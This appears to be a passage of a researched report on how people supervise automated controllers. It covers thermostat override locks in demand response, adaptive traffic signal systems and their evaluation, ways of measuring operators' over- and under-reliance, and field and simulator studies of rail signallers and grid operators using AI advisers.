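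Most people do not override, however, so the lock adds less than the size of the programme suggests. If Xcel's 22,000 homes had each saved 1 kilowatt, and 5 per cent of those remaining had overridden every hour, the programme would still have delivered 17.9 megawatts after four hours, and the lock would have added about 4 megawatts. If overrides do halve the savings, the lock would have added 11 megawatts.

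But a lock stops residents from changing the thermostat at once when someone in the house is ill. They have to reach a call centre first, probably on its busiest day. The burden also fell on fewer than 2 per cent of Xcel's electricity customers in Colorado, who numbered about 1.3 million according to Boston 25 News, while the rest could cool their homes as they liked.

A lock can also weaken the programme by driving participants away. In the example of 10,000 homes, it raises the demand reduction after four hours from 8.1 megawatts to 10. If more than 19 per cent of participants then left in anger, the programme would cut demand by less in the next emergency with a lock than without one. Even a few departures reduce the savings from every ordinary event, and Colorado had 35 ordinary events before its first locked one. The Indiana cooperatives' energy adviser instead told worried members,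 "you have the final say", and only two declined to join after such conversations.

Utilities can discourage overrides without forbidding them. In British Columbia, a customer who overrides one of Google's demand response events may lose the reward. In Sacramento, some participants pay an extra 50 cents per kilowatt-hour during events in return for slightly lower summer prices at other times. Running a 3-kilowatt air conditioner for an hour during an event therefore costs them $1.50 more, and a family with a sick child can choose to pay that without asking permission.

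Liddell and colleagues found that these participants saved an average of 0.98 kilowatts, compared with 0.74 for the others, and about twice as much as the others in the fourth hour. But SMUD had mostly recruited customers whose habits already suited the tariff, so the price may explain only part of the difference. A fee is also harder on poorer households.

The simplest alternative is to enrol more homes. In the same example, a utility could reach 10 megawatts after four hours by adding about 2,300 homes instead of locking the thermostats in 10,000. At Xcel's rates, the added homes would cost roughly $285,000 in the first year and $57,000 a year after that, plus marketing and fees to thermostat makers. If overrides halve the savings, the utility would need to double the programme, and a lock would look more attractive.

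On present evidence, a guaranteed override is the better rule for ordinary events and most emergencies. Seattle City Light promises never to reverse a customer's decision to opt out. Tools for blocking overrides are easy to obtain, however. One of the two brands in the CalFlexHub tests offered programme managers a setting that blocks them, but the researchers did not use it.

A utility that wants to keep a lock for the rare case where it would prevent a power cut should ask households for separate consent, pay them extra and exempt homes with medical needs. The thermostat should display why it is locked and when the lock will end, which would have saved Bledsoe $99. It should also have a built-in indoor temperature limit above which normal cooling resumes, whatever signal the utility sends.

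## Supervising adaptive traffic signals

A resident who is too hot can turn a thermostat back down, but someone waiting to cross a road can only press a button, and the software registers the same press whether one person is waiting or forty. Only engineers and control-room staff can overrule an adaptive signal system, and they see most junctions only through a camera. They have to balance one group's waiting time against another's, but the software measures some groups much better than others.

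### How SCATS times Dublin's signals

Dublin has used SCATS, the Sydney Coordinated Adaptive Traffic System, since the late 1980s. It controlled about 850 of the city's roughly 1,000 signals when a reporter visited the control room for Dublin Inquirer's *Who, or What, Decides the Rhythm of Dublin’s Traffic Lights?* The rest were mostly small pedestrian crossings away from major junctions. Coletta and Kitchin describe the system and its supervisors in *Algorhythmic governance*, based on interviews and time one of the researchers spent in the control room.

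Wire loops in the road surface detect each vehicle and the gap before the next one. When traffic flows through a green light at full capacity, the gaps are short and regular. Longer gaps mean that the signal is wasting green time. SCATS expresses this as the degree of saturation, which is roughly the share of the green that traffic fully uses:

Degree of saturation = (green time − wasted time) ÷ green time

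Wasted time = total time in gaps − number of gaps × length of a gap at full flow

Suppose a side street has a green of 30 seconds, and its detector loop is empty for 20 of them, spread over eight gaps. At full flow each gap would last about one second, so eight of the empty seconds are unavoidable and the other 12 are wasted. Subtracting the wasted time leaves 18 seconds of used green, so the degree of saturation is 18 ÷ 30, or 60 per cent.

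SCATS adjusts green times to even out the degree of saturation among the approaches to a junction. If the main road fully uses 38 of its 40 seconds of green, it is at 95 per cent, and if the side street uses 18 of its 30, it is at 60 per cent. Together they use 56 of 70 seconds, or 80 per cent. Both would be at 80 per cent if the main road had 47.5 seconds and the side street 22.5, so the software moves green time in that direction. It updates the timings about every two cycles.

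When every approach is nearly saturated, shifting green time between them no longer helps, so the software lengthens the cycle instead. Each change of phase wastes a few seconds while one stream stops and another starts. If these losses total ten seconds per cycle, traffic can use 88 per cent of an 80-second cycle and 92 per cent of a 120-second one.

A regional computer coordinates the junctions in groups. Each group contains one critical junction, its smaller neighbours and nearby pedestrian crossings, which all share a cycle length. Further offsets link the groups to each other. In heavy traffic, many junctions along a road may run together, then split into smaller clusters as traffic lightens. The controller at each junction can still end a green early or skip a phase that nobody has requested.

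Longer cycles cost pedestrians more than they gain drivers. For someone who arrives at a random moment:

Average wait = (cycle − walk time)² ÷ (2 × cycle)

With a seven-second walk signal, lengthening the cycle from 80 to 120 seconds gives traffic four percentage points more green time but raises the average pedestrian wait from 33 to 53 seconds. Dublin's engineers allow cycles of 40 to 130 seconds, but the cycles rarely go below 60 or above 80, because staff consider a longer wait too much for pedestrians.

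Dublin was still using SCATS in the second half of 2025, according to the city council's *Traffic Volumes from SCATS Traffic Management System Jul-Dec 2025 DCC*. The city's development plan now aims to shift travel towards walking, cycling and public transport, as a council presentation explains. Degree of saturation doesn't directly measure any of these, so engineers have to pursue that aim through the limits and priorities they set.

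### What Dublin's operators can and cannot change

The control room has nine main desks facing a wall of screens, and staff work there around the clock. The supervisor, the police, the bus company and a motoring organisation that supplies traffic news each have a desk, and a local radio station broadcasts from a corner during rush hours. Coletta and Kitchin counted 380 cameras, 800 sensors and about 1,000 buses that report their positions. Operators also receive phone calls and read social media posts.

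These sources help explain what the loops detect. For example, when a loop shows that traffic has stopped, a camera can show that a van has broken down in the bus lane. Buses can also create a conflict within the software, because SCATS changes the phases to let an approaching bus through, which sometimes causes congestion on the other approaches.

The city learns of some problems only through complaints. Ciarán Cuffe, who chaired the council's transport committee, told Dublin Inquirer that these complaints often conflict, with a driver saying it takes too long to get through the lights and someone else saying they cannot get an elderly father across in time. At one point each area of the city had a backlog of hundreds of such queries.

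To intervene, an operator opens a pie chart of a junction's cycle, with a slice for each phase, and changes the length of a phase. Engineers have already followed a national manual to define which movements may run together and the minimum time for each. If the operator enters a green or red time below the safety minimum, SCATS rejects it and restores the configured value.

Suppose a queue is blocking the quays and an operator tries to cut a pedestrian crossing from 20 seconds to five. If the minimum is 12, SCATS rejects the change, but the operator can still choose 12. The operator may be right about the queue, but the camera may not show someone who has just stepped off the kerb.

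The software can retime signals without approval, and the operator can overrule it, but neither can go below the minimum during a shift. Only the engineers who configure the junction can change that figure, and they do it in advance, when they can consult the manual and have no traffic queue to manage. A Dublin operator can therefore know beforehand which changes will fail. Australia's grid operators lacked that certainty in June 2022, when the dispatch software sometimes broke limits they had set.

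### Seattle's dispute over walk signals

A safety minimum protects people who are already crossing, but it doesn't limit how long others wait at the kerb. In April 2017 the Seattle Department of Transportation (SDOT) introduced another adaptive system, SCOOT, on Mercer Street, a busy route to the I-5 freeway. SDOT said in *City of Seattle introduces Mercer Adaptive Signal System To Keep Traffic Moving* (2017) that the system's purpose was to help vehicles move more efficiently.

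Two weeks later, SDOT was answering complaints from pedestrians. Its *Adapting to Mercer Street* (2017) explained that the system had detectors for cars, buses and bicycles but could register pedestrians only through the push button. If nobody pressed it, the walk signal did not appear, even when traffic in the same direction had a green light. SDOT argued that showing the walk signal in every cycle would be inefficient and would slow everyone else, including pedestrians on the adjacent streets. It had also shortened the walk signal to improve traffic flow, while keeping the minimum time needed to cross. SDOT said that people nevertheless had more opportunities to cross Mercer than before.

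Pedestrians may start crossing during the walk signal, and the flashing "don't walk" that follows gives them time to finish. At six junctions the walk signal lasted only seven seconds. Someone who arrived just after it ended had to wait for the next cycle, even if the cars alongside still had plenty of green time left.

By July, signal staff had raised the walk time to 15 seconds at three of these junctions and 40 seconds at the other three. SDOT's *More Time to Walk along Mercer* (2017) reported that travel times on Mercer did not get worse over the following two weeks. If the cycle was 120 seconds, raising the walk time from seven to 40 seconds would cut the average pedestrian wait from 53 seconds to 27.

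Staff had worked out the extra time by looking at how much green SCOOT already gave the traffic. The short walk signals at these six crossings had therefore given pedestrians less time without noticeably helping drivers. A short walk signal does let the software end the green sooner, because once the walk signal starts, the green has to last until both it and the flashing period have ended. If the flashing period is 15 seconds, the software can end the green after 22 seconds with the short signal but only after 55 with the long one. This makes little difference if the green runs for a minute in nearly every cycle anyway.

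The Urbanist (2018), a Seattle publication that favours walking and public transport, complained that the signals still periodically skipped the walk phase. It wrote that the system had helped cars modestly but had done great harm to pedestrians' safety and mobility. SDOT's own account of the push buttons supports the complaint about waiting more directly than the one about safety.

Whether such a system is efficient depends on whose time is counted. Suppose that in one hour 1,500 vehicles, carrying an average of 1.3 people, each save four seconds at a junction, while 400 pedestrians each wait 20 seconds longer. The people in vehicles gain 7,800 seconds and the pedestrians lose 8,000. A report on vehicle travel times would still show an improvement, and the software could not correct this mistake because it has no count of the people waiting at the kerb.

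The safety minimum is also a policy choice. It depends on an assumed walking speed, and a street 20 metres wide takes 18 seconds to cross at 1.1 metres per second but 22 at 0.9. Seattle changed its formulas to give people more time, as Ionescu (2021) reports in *Seattle Recalculates Walk Signal Timing to Make Crossings Safer for Pedestrians*. In a later project near the university, pedestrians no longer had to press a button to get the walk signal. SDOT's *University District Transportation Technology & Safety Improvements* reports that this project directly influenced a citywide policy change.

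### Why some agencies switched their systems off

Seattle had staff who could find spare seconds in SCOOT's timings, but many agencies lacked such staff. In a National Academies survey published in 2010, 34 of the 42 North American agencies contacted responded, as did 11 agencies abroad. Installing an adaptive system cost about $65,000 per junction and took 18 months on average from funding to full operation.

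Of these agencies, 79 per cent were satisfied with their systems and 73 per cent would install the same one again. About 90 per cent of those with 50 or more adaptive junctions would do so, compared with 47 per cent of those with fewer. The National Academies attribute the gap to the larger agencies' greater resources and the extra attention they get from vendors. The gap may also arise because agencies that like their systems tend to expand them. The sample is also small, since the percentages imply that only about 16 agencies with small systems answered this question.

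The agencies found that adaptive control needed less physical maintenance but more engineering skill, because someone has to understand why the software chose a timing and which setting would change it. Few agencies could afford thorough training. Some users called the system a black box whose behaviour was hard to explain. Some also complained of skipped phases, as pedestrians in Seattle later did.

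A few agencies had switched their systems off. One cited a combination of budget cuts, staff moved to other jobs, and construction that removed many of the detectors. Others had badly placed detectors, faulty hardware and software, or no demonstrated benefit. One system was incompatible with ramp metering, the signals that release cars onto a freeway a few at a time. If an adaptive system sends cars to the ramp faster than the meter releases them, the queue can fill the junction. Another agency returned most of its signals to conventional coordination.

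Some publicity campaigns led to more complaints because drivers expected improvements that they could not see, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Be sure to conduct a detailed evaluation* (2012), a digest of the survey's lessons.

### The on-off test in Mesa

Satisfaction is weak evidence that the signals work better, but an agency can test whether they do by turning the system off. Mesa, Arizona, allowed this around a shopping mall where it had run SCATS for over a year. Gettman, Fok and colleagues (2013), in *Measures of Effectiveness and Validation Guidance for Adaptive Signal Control Technologies*, alternated between SCATS and the city's ordinary coordinated plans for randomised periods from September to December 2012. Their calendar shows 56 days with SCATS on and 45 with it off.

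They drove cars with GPS along eight routes, put Bluetooth readers at three junctions to time passing phones and other devices, laid counting tubes across the road, and logged every signal change and detector reading at five junctions. The main results were:

| Measure | Result with SCATS, compared with coordinated plans |
|---|---|
| Average travel time by GPS | 2 to 16 seconds longer on seven routes, 20 seconds shorter on one |
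| Reliability of travel time | Better on some routes, worse on others |
| Share of northbound cars reaching the main junction on green, weekdays from 9 am to 5 pm | 15 to 21 percentage points lower |
| Balance of green time among approaches | Acceptable under both |
| Time for a set number of vehicles to pass | Shorter at five of eight counting points, no clear difference at three |

The city wanted fair access to the mall and a smooth run along Power Road to the freeway. Both kinds of control provided fair access, but neither provided a smooth run, since cars on Power Road stopped at least twice per mile. SCATS seemed to clear traffic faster. On northbound Power Road, 3,000 vehicles took three hours to pass under the coordinated plans and about ten minutes less with SCATS. However, that comparison used only eight days of counts, so a few unusual days could account for part of the difference.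 Gettman and colleagues also contradict themselves on whether SCATS favoured northbound or southbound traffic.

A hardware fault took SCATS down from 23 to 26 November, and each junction ran on its own, but the calendar still marks those days as adaptive. They include the day after Thanksgiving, one of the busiest shopping days of the year. Any comparison that included them would have credited SCATS with four days of traffic it did not control.

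Percentage improvements could also be misleading. At one quiet junction, SCATS seemed to use green time more than 60 per cent better early on Sunday mornings and late in the evenings, but the real benefit was negligible because only one or two vehicles were arriving at a time.

The test also showed that the people in charge could explain little of the system's behavior. At the main junction, pedestrian crossing times lengthened the green for the cross street, and queues formed on Power Road. The researchers expected SCATS to respond with a longer cycle, but it did not, and they could not determine why. City staff were reluctant to experiment with the settings because most of those who had bought and installed the system had changed jobs or retired. Bainbridge had worried about this problem in the second generation of operators, and here it appeared after only about a year of operation.

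### Why alternating days beats before-and-after

Most evaluations compare traffic before an adaptive system is installed with traffic some months later. Suppose the system shortens a trip by five seconds, but new shops open and add 12. Trips are then seven seconds slower than before, and the city may scrap a system that works. If the city alternates between the two kinds of control during the same weeks, the new shops slow trips equally under both, and the five-second saving remains visible. Each weekday should appear about equally often under each kind of control, because Friday traffic differs from Tuesday traffic. Mesa fell somewhat short of this, with the adaptive system on for nine Wednesdays and off for five.

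Alternating between adaptive control and fixed plans does not make the comparison fair if the fixed plans are poor. Nearly any adaptive system will look good against plans that nobody has updated for five years, and Gettman and colleagues note that some past evaluations deliberately made the earlier timings look as bad as possible. But a test against freshly updated plans misses a major benefit of adaptive control, that its timings do not go out of date. An agency can measure this benefit by repeating the test every year against the same fixed plans. If the gap widens from two seconds to six, the extra four seconds are roughly the time drivers lose because the plans have aged.

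The main obstacle is political. Officials who have just paid for a system don't want to turn it off, since the public may think they are deliberately making traffic worse.

### Deciding whether to keep, tune or switch off a system

The advice from Mesa and from the 2010 survey can be combined into a procedure for an agency that already has an adaptive system:

1. Write down what the signals should achieve, with a measure for each group of users. Include side streets and the average and longest wait for pedestrians, or the test will count only drivers on the main road.
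2. Repair broken detectors, wrong clocks and outdated plans. These fixes cost far less than an adaptive system and sometimes bring most of its benefit.
3. Alternate between adaptive control and the updated plans for several weeks, quiet hours included. Log every failure, and leave those days out of the averages.
4. Keep the system if it meets the aims and the fixed plans don't. Tune it if one group gains at another's expense, by changing walk times or cycle limits as Seattle did, and then test again.
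5. Switch it off where it makes no difference and costs more to run, or where nobody on the staff can maintain its detectors and explain its timings.

An agency can decide to use adaptive control only at some junctions or hours. One agency in the survey ran its adaptive system only in heavy traffic, because ordinary signals that respond to each arriving car worked better at quiet times. Staffing deserves as much weight as travel time in this decision, because a system that saves three seconds per trip this year may lose that gain next year if the only engineer who understands it leaves.

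### When the central computer fails

Agencies also have to know what the signals will do without the software, and Gettman and colleagues recommend testing this in every evaluation. Junctions may fall back to coordinated plans, or each may respond to its own detectors, as in Mesa. In the worst cases, signals get stuck in one phase or start flashing.

In November 2009, the computer that coordinated traffic signals in Montgomery County, Maryland, failed. It dated from about 1980 and was not adaptive, but it synchronised some 750 signals and switched them to rush-hour plans. *Montgomery traffic light meltdown highlights age of system* (Washington Examiner, 2009) reports that the computer crashed just before midnight on 3 November. Crews restarted it, but by 3 am it had crashed again. The county did not reconnect every signal until 11 pm on 5 November, 44 hours later.

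The signals kept running on their ordinary timing for quiet hours and did not change over for the morning rush, The Washington Times (2009) reported. County officials said this was not a safety problem. The fallback timing gave each direction its turn but left main roads with too little green time, and neighbouring signals were no longer coordinated. Traffic backed up on several major roads for two days.

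Crews went out and adjusted about 200 signals by hand, using reports from bus drivers and a traffic-spotting aeroplane to choose which ones. At that pace, resetting all 750 would have taken about a week. Meanwhile, the county made its buses free, and technicians tracked down a retired contractor to confirm their diagnosis before they replaced a part.

Afterwards the county installed equipment at 200 junctions to keep the signals on time without the central computer, and planned to add it at 200 more. This was probably the most useful remedy, because a signal with its own clock and stored plans can start the rush-hour timing by itself. The old computer disrupted at least one more morning commute, as Washington Examiner's *Montgomery computers snarl morning commute again* describes. The county sped up the replacement it had planned before the failure. Washington Examiner's *New Montgomery County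 traffic system replaces room-size computer* (2012) reported that the $25 million system was in place in June 2012.

An agency that doubts its adaptive signal controller can switch it off with less risk than a power grid operator can, because a junction can run for days on a mediocre plan, although queues will be long. The fallback plans still need regular updating. An agency whose adaptive system works well has little reason to look at them, and after five years they may no longer suit a road where a school has opened and a factory has closed.

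### Adaptive control today

Adaptive control is fairly common in the United States, but usually on a small scale. In a 2023 survey, 36 per cent of the state highway districts that run signals used it, as did 21 per cent of local agencies, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *ITS Technologies at Signalized Intersections*. Among those users, 86 per cent of state districts and 55 per cent of local agencies had it at fewer than a quarter of their junctions. Most operators of adaptive signals therefore supervise conventional ones too, and have to remember which is which when they intervene.

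People still adjust signals directly when they have information that the detectors don't provide. During the football World Cup in June 2026, Atlanta ran nearly a dozen command centres whose staff could change signal timings in real time, including the length of a green light, according to WSB-TV's *Command centers monitoring traffic, making changes in real time* (2026). An operator who knows when a match will end can adjust the signals before the crowd reaches the first detector.

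Cities often report the results of newer systems in ways that are hard to check. In its University District project, SDOT connected signals to the fire department's live dispatch data and found that emergency vehicles' arrivals on green improved by 129 per cent. If that refers to the share of arrivals, the share must have started below 44 per cent, since it cannot exceed 100. The figure would fit a rise from 10 to 23 per cent or from 40 to 92, which would be very different results for an ambulance crew.

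In September 2026, the City of West Allis, Wisconsin, announced that it had completed an "AI-based traffic optimization" project to manage the disruption it expected from the reconstruction of the I-94 freeway. Roadworks are a promising use for such software because drivers change their routes from one stage of the work to the next, so fixed signal plans soon no longer match the traffic. But construction can also remove the detectors the software depends on, as happened to one of the agencies in the 2010 survey that gave up on adaptive signals. West Allis could run a fair test by alternating daily between the software and fixed plans within each stage of the work, provided that its engineers keep the fixed plans up to date.

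## Measuring whether operators trust the controller too much or too little

A city can test its signal software by switching it off on alternate days, but testing the people who supervise a controller takes more work because someone has to judge their individual decisions. The override rate is the easiest figure to collect, but it is a poor measure of whether operators are right to override the controller.

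### Why an override rate is not enough

Suppose a controller issues 1,000 instructions, 50 of them wrong, and the operator overrides 60:

| | Controller wrong | Controller right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator overrides | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Operator accepts | 30 | 910 | 940 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The operator misses 30 of the 50 errors, or 60 per cent, and needlessly overrides 40 of the 950 good instructions, or about 4 per cent. That makes 60 overrides in 1,000 instructions, a rate of 6 per cent, which is close to the controller's error rate of 5 per cent. But similar override and error rates don't show that the operator's trust is well calibrated. A much better operator could also override 60 instructions, 45 of them wrong, and miss only a tenth of the errors, while someone who picked 60 instructions at random would catch about three.

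The operator in the table relies on the controller too much in 30 cases and too little in 40, so judging the operator means weighing the two kinds of mistake against each other. If a missed error counts as a loss of 100 and a needless override as a loss of 1, the 50 errors would add up to a loss of 5,000 without an operator. With the operator, the loss is 30 × 100 + 40 × 1, or 3,040. But only 930 of the operator's decisions are correct, and accepting everything would have given 950. A manager who went by the share of correct decisions would remove an operator who reduces losses by 39 per cent. Removing the operator would be right if both kinds of mistake counted equally.

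These penalties make sense only while needless overrides are few. By the same arithmetic, an operator who overrode all 1,000 instructions would receive a total penalty of just 950. But that operator would be running the whole system by hand, and each needless override would soon deserve a penalty far greater than 1.

The override rate also changes when the software is updated. If an update cuts the errors from 50 to 10 and the operator still catches 40 per cent of errors and overrides 4.2 per cent of good instructions, overrides fall from 60 to about 46. A manager could easily mistake this for growing trust, although the operator's trust has not changed.

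Researchers have not agreed on a normal rate of acceptance either. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists three definitions of excessive reliance. One is accepting advice more often than the system is right. The operator in the table does not meet this definition, accepting 94 per cent of instructions from a controller that is right 95 per cent of the time. Another is accepting wrong advice more often than right advice. The operator does not meet this one either, despite accepting 60 per cent of the wrong instructions, because they accept 96 per cent of the right ones.

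The most demanding definition compares how often operators accept wrong advice when they would have been right alone with how often they accept right advice when they would have been wrong alone. Reliance is excessive if the first rate is higher. Ordinary logs are not enough to apply this definition, because they do not record what the operator would have done without the controller.

Asking operators how much they trust the controller does not show whether they trust it too much or too little. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that trust scores do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. People may trust a system because it usually agrees with them. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that a test has to measure both whether people catch errors and whether they leave correct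 output alone. Otherwise, an operator who rejected everything would get full marks. It adds that people must know which decisions are theirs to make, as PJM's dispatchers must when none of the proposed solutions looks right.

### British signallers at work

The most detailed field evidence comes from Britain, where signallers have worked with automatic route setting since the late 1980s. *Appropriate automation of rail signalling systems* (Balfe, 2010), a doctoral thesis, combined workplace observations, interviews and a simulator experiment. The observations covered 21 signallers at eight workstations in four signalling centres. Each session lasted 90 minutes, and three signallers took part twice, making 24 sessions. All 21 had at least five years' experience with the system.

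Every session ran from 4.30 to 6 pm, so the signallers observed at any one workstation dealt with nearly the same trains. Every five seconds, a researcher noted what the signaller was doing. Afterwards the signallers rated their agreement with 19 statements about such things as the system's reliability, how well they understood it and whether they trusted it.

| Activity | Average share of time | Lowest | Highest |
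|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 48% | 16% | 73% |
| Quiet time (nothing to do with signalling) | 22% | 4% | 66% |
| Planning | 11% | 3% | 23% |
| Intervening | 9% | 1% | 19% |
| Communicating | 8% | 0.4% | 21% |

A typical intervention took about eight seconds, so intervening 9 per cent of the time amounts to roughly one intervention every minute and a half. Operators stepped in regularly rather than sitting idle until something broke. Even in quiet periods, nobody left the workstation for as long as three minutes.

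Signallers handling the same trains behaved very differently. At one workstation, quiet time averaged 45 per cent across three sessions, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. One signaller chose not to use automatic route setting at all. Another was observed twice at the same workstation and intervened far more on one day than on the other, though everything ran smoothly on both, so a single session is a poor guide even to one person's habits.

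To allow for differences between workstations, the analysis ranked the signallers at each one as low, medium or high for monitoring, intervening and quiet time. Those who intervened less were more likely to agree that they understood how the system works and the reasons for its decisions, that it informs them of its planned actions, and that they trust it. Those with more quiet time were more likely to believe the system was right when they were unsure about one of its decisions. The amount of monitoring was not significantly linked to any of the answers.

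Understanding may matter so much here because the system does not show which route it will set next. Signallers who can't predict the route may step in early to be safe instead of waiting. Stepping in often could also limit their understanding, since it gives them fewer chances to learn what the software would have done. Balfe's thesis identifies feedback as a weakness that makes the system hard to understand and predict, and its interviews and experiment support this.

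The statistical evidence is weak, with only 19 questionnaires in the analysis and 13 people in the comparison of high and low intervention. The study tested 19 statements against three activities, for a total of 57 tests, of which about three would look significant by chance. The study found nine significant results, more than chance would usually produce. But people who trust a system tend to agree with several similar statements, so the seven results on intervention may all reflect one difference. None of the nine would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests.

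For measuring reliance, the greater gap is that nobody recorded whether the interventions were right. The study treats them as disuse, but a signaller who stops the software from sending a slow train out ahead of an express is supervising it well. All the signallers agreed that the system performs well in normal running, but they strongly disagreed that it does during disruption. If they are right, many of their interventions were probably justified. Without a record of which ones were, we can't tell whether the signaller who intervened most was the best of the 21 or the worst. NESO's finding that individual engineers had only a weak effect on skips also doesn't show whether the skips were right.

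### The signallers in a simulator

*Impact of Automation*, a 2015 paper by Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, measured performance as well as behaviour. Six experienced signallers from a London signal box each ran the same simulated half hour of traffic three times, once setting every route by hand, once using fixed routes that trains follow until someone cancels them, and once using automatic route setting. Fifteen minutes into each run, the researchers closed a platform at a busy station. The signallers rated their workload from 1 to 9 every two minutes, and the simulator scored the result against the timetable.

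| Type of control | Workload before the closure | Workload after it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 4.4 | 5.5 | 75% |
| Fixed routes | 3.3 | 4.4 | 82% |
| Automatic route setting | 1.8 | 3.7 | 85% |

When the platform closed, workload doubled under automatic route setting, a steeper rise than under fixed routes or manual control. This fits the pattern Bainbridge described, in which automation helps least when the operator most needs it. But workload after the closure was still lower than under manual control before it, so the software hardly left the signallers worse off. Their scores also varied least with automatic route setting. However, two of the six signallers did better with fixed routes, and the average difference between the two kinds of automation was small enough to be due to chance.

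In each 15-minute half, the signallers spent an average of about six minutes sitting back and watching when software set the routes automatically, four minutes with fixed routes, and about 20 seconds when they set routes by hand. With automatic route setting, they also used reminders much more. Reminders are electronic blocks that stop anyone from routing a train over a piece of track. They exist for safety, but signallers had found that they could also use them to steer the software. A log that counted only changed routes would miss this kind of override.

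The researchers never ran the software alone, so they could not tell whether the signallers raised or lowered the score of 85 per cent that they and the software achieved together. The simulator also gave only one score for each half hour, so the researchers could not compare performance in normal running with performance during disruption, when the signallers' judgement should matter most.

### Laboratory evidence on complacency

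Complacency means checking automation less than its reliability warrants. It is easier to study in a laboratory, where researchers decide when the automation fails and so know which decisions were right. Among the studies that Balfe and colleagues review, Metzger and Parasuraman gave experienced air traffic controllers software that detected conflicts between aircraft. The software improved their performance only when it caught every conflict. Röttger, Bali and Manzey found that people looked up less information and intervened less often as the automation did more for them.

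The signallers who sat back and watched in the London simulator fit the second finding. But less checking is not necessarily complacency. If a controller becomes ten times more reliable, an operator with other work to do should check it less. A researcher can call the reduction complacent only with a standard for how much checking is appropriate at a given error rate, and in a real control room the error rate is often unknown. Bagheri and Jamieson found that people adjust their monitoring to the automation's reliability, which is what calibrated trust requires.

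In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and members of the public answered questions about tutoring, some with AI suggestions and some without. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestions made more mistakes than those who did not. Wrong suggestions misled members of the public more than tutors in most versions of the test, but not when the AI gave only written reasoning.

The group without suggestions is important because people also make mistakes alone, so not every missed error comes from relying on the controller. If the operator in the earlier table would have missed 20 of the 50 errors without any software, only ten of the 30 misses would be due to over-reliance. Training in how to supervise the controller might prevent those ten, but preventing the other 20 would take better information or more skill.

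Explaining an AI's recommendations may not correct misplaced trust. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* cites an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. The joint decisions were no more accurate with explanations than when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

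How much of this applies to control rooms is uncertain. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 experiments used novices. Signallers have years of practice and can override one route while leaving the rest to the software, whereas laboratory participants often have to choose between using the automation and switching it off. The experiment with air traffic controllers suggests that expertise does not fully protect people from imperfect automation, but it does not show how many errors a grid dispatcher or signaller would miss.

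### Experiments with grid and rail operators

GridOptions, tested at TenneT, is one of the first AI-based advisers to reach a grid control room. It looks up to 24 hours ahead and suggests ways to relieve overloaded lines. It gives operators several options with evidence for and against each, instead of one recommendation to accept or reject, and its designers expect this to reduce both over-reliance and disuse. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested it with all eight senior operators who used it.

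Each operator did 11 small tasks. Four completed them flawlessly, the others needed some help, and the average score was 90 out of 100. The average for trust and acceptance was 69. Three operators also rated the tool on workload and usability, and gave it nearly perfect marks. Two of these three had been chosen for their excellent results in the tasks, so their ratings are probably too high.

Viebahn and colleagues point out that the test did not include a case in which the AI gave poor advice. It therefore covered only the column of the accept-or-override table where the controller is right. A score of 90 shows that the operators could use the tool, but they might still have followed bad advice from it. We also can't tell whether a trust score of 69 is too high or too low without knowing how often the advice is good.

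A later study at TenneT suggests that a single measure of reliance would miss important differences. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, asked operators to think aloud as they worked. The operators' decisions depended heavily on how much time they had and how uncertain the forecast was. A day ahead, they have plenty of time, but the forecasts may disagree, so it is too early to commit to a plan. In real time, the problem is clear, but they need an answer quickly. An operator who declines a plan the day before may be waiting for a better forecast, and it would be a mistake to count this as disuse.

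Both TenneT studies are connected with AI4REALNET, a European project that develops AI for power grids, railways and air traffic control. It has a budget of about €4 million and runs from October 2023 to March 2027. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a progress report on the EU's research portal, describes an evaluation plan with 12 scenarios and 62 indicators, including measures of trust and workload. Separate software simulates failures and cyberattacks to test how well the AI performs under them. According to AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols*, the project will produce its results in two validation campaigns.

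The progress report covers the period to September 2025 and describes methods but gives no results from operators. Bessa (2026), the project's coordinator, said in the presentation *AINETUS* that the partners planned to bring the components together at the French grid operator RTE in April 2026. One component predicts when the AI is about to fail. If operators received these warnings, researchers could test whether the operators became more careful only when the AI was likely to fail or all the time.

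In the United States, Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) addressed a basic problem in scoring such tests in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*. When the loss of a line or plant would overload the grid, operators can usually prevent the overload in more than one way, so their response can't be scored against a single right answer. The researchers instead measured how long operators took, how much equipment they changed, and how far the grid remained outside its limits afterwards. They also gave a trust questionnaire and used heart rate to estimate mental effort. They tried the method with only one pilot participant, so it is mainly useful as a design for larger tests.

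German train dispatchers have used an automated adviser in live operation. *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (Zieger and Richta, 2025) describes a pilot in six areas with 500 to 2,200 trains a day. The software suggests ways to reduce delays, such as having one train overtake another. It has 60 seconds to find a solution, and passes it on only if it can prove that it is within 10 per cent of the best possible. Dispatchers can give each suggestion an anonymous thumbs up or down.

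In the pilot, a manager could easily mistake the effects of a cumbersome procedure for distrust. The advice appears in a separate window. The dispatcher has to read it, find the trains on the main system, decide whether the suggestion is reasonable and telephone the person who sets the signals. Zieger and Richta report that good advice can go unused as a result, especially when many trains are in conflict. If each suggestion takes 90 seconds to handle, ten of them take 15 minutes, which is most of the 20 minutes the software typically looks ahead.

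DB InfraGO therefore wants dispatchers to be able to accept or reject advice on their main screens and pass it on electronically. Railway Gazette International's *DB InfraGO embraces artifical intelligence to support train dispatchers* reported that it planned to add the advice to those screens by December 2026 and introduce electronic acceptance from 2027. If acceptance then rises sharply, the phone calls were probably a major reason it had been low. The change would also create a record of every accepted and rejected suggestion, which anonymous thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings cannot provide.

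### How a control room can measure reliance

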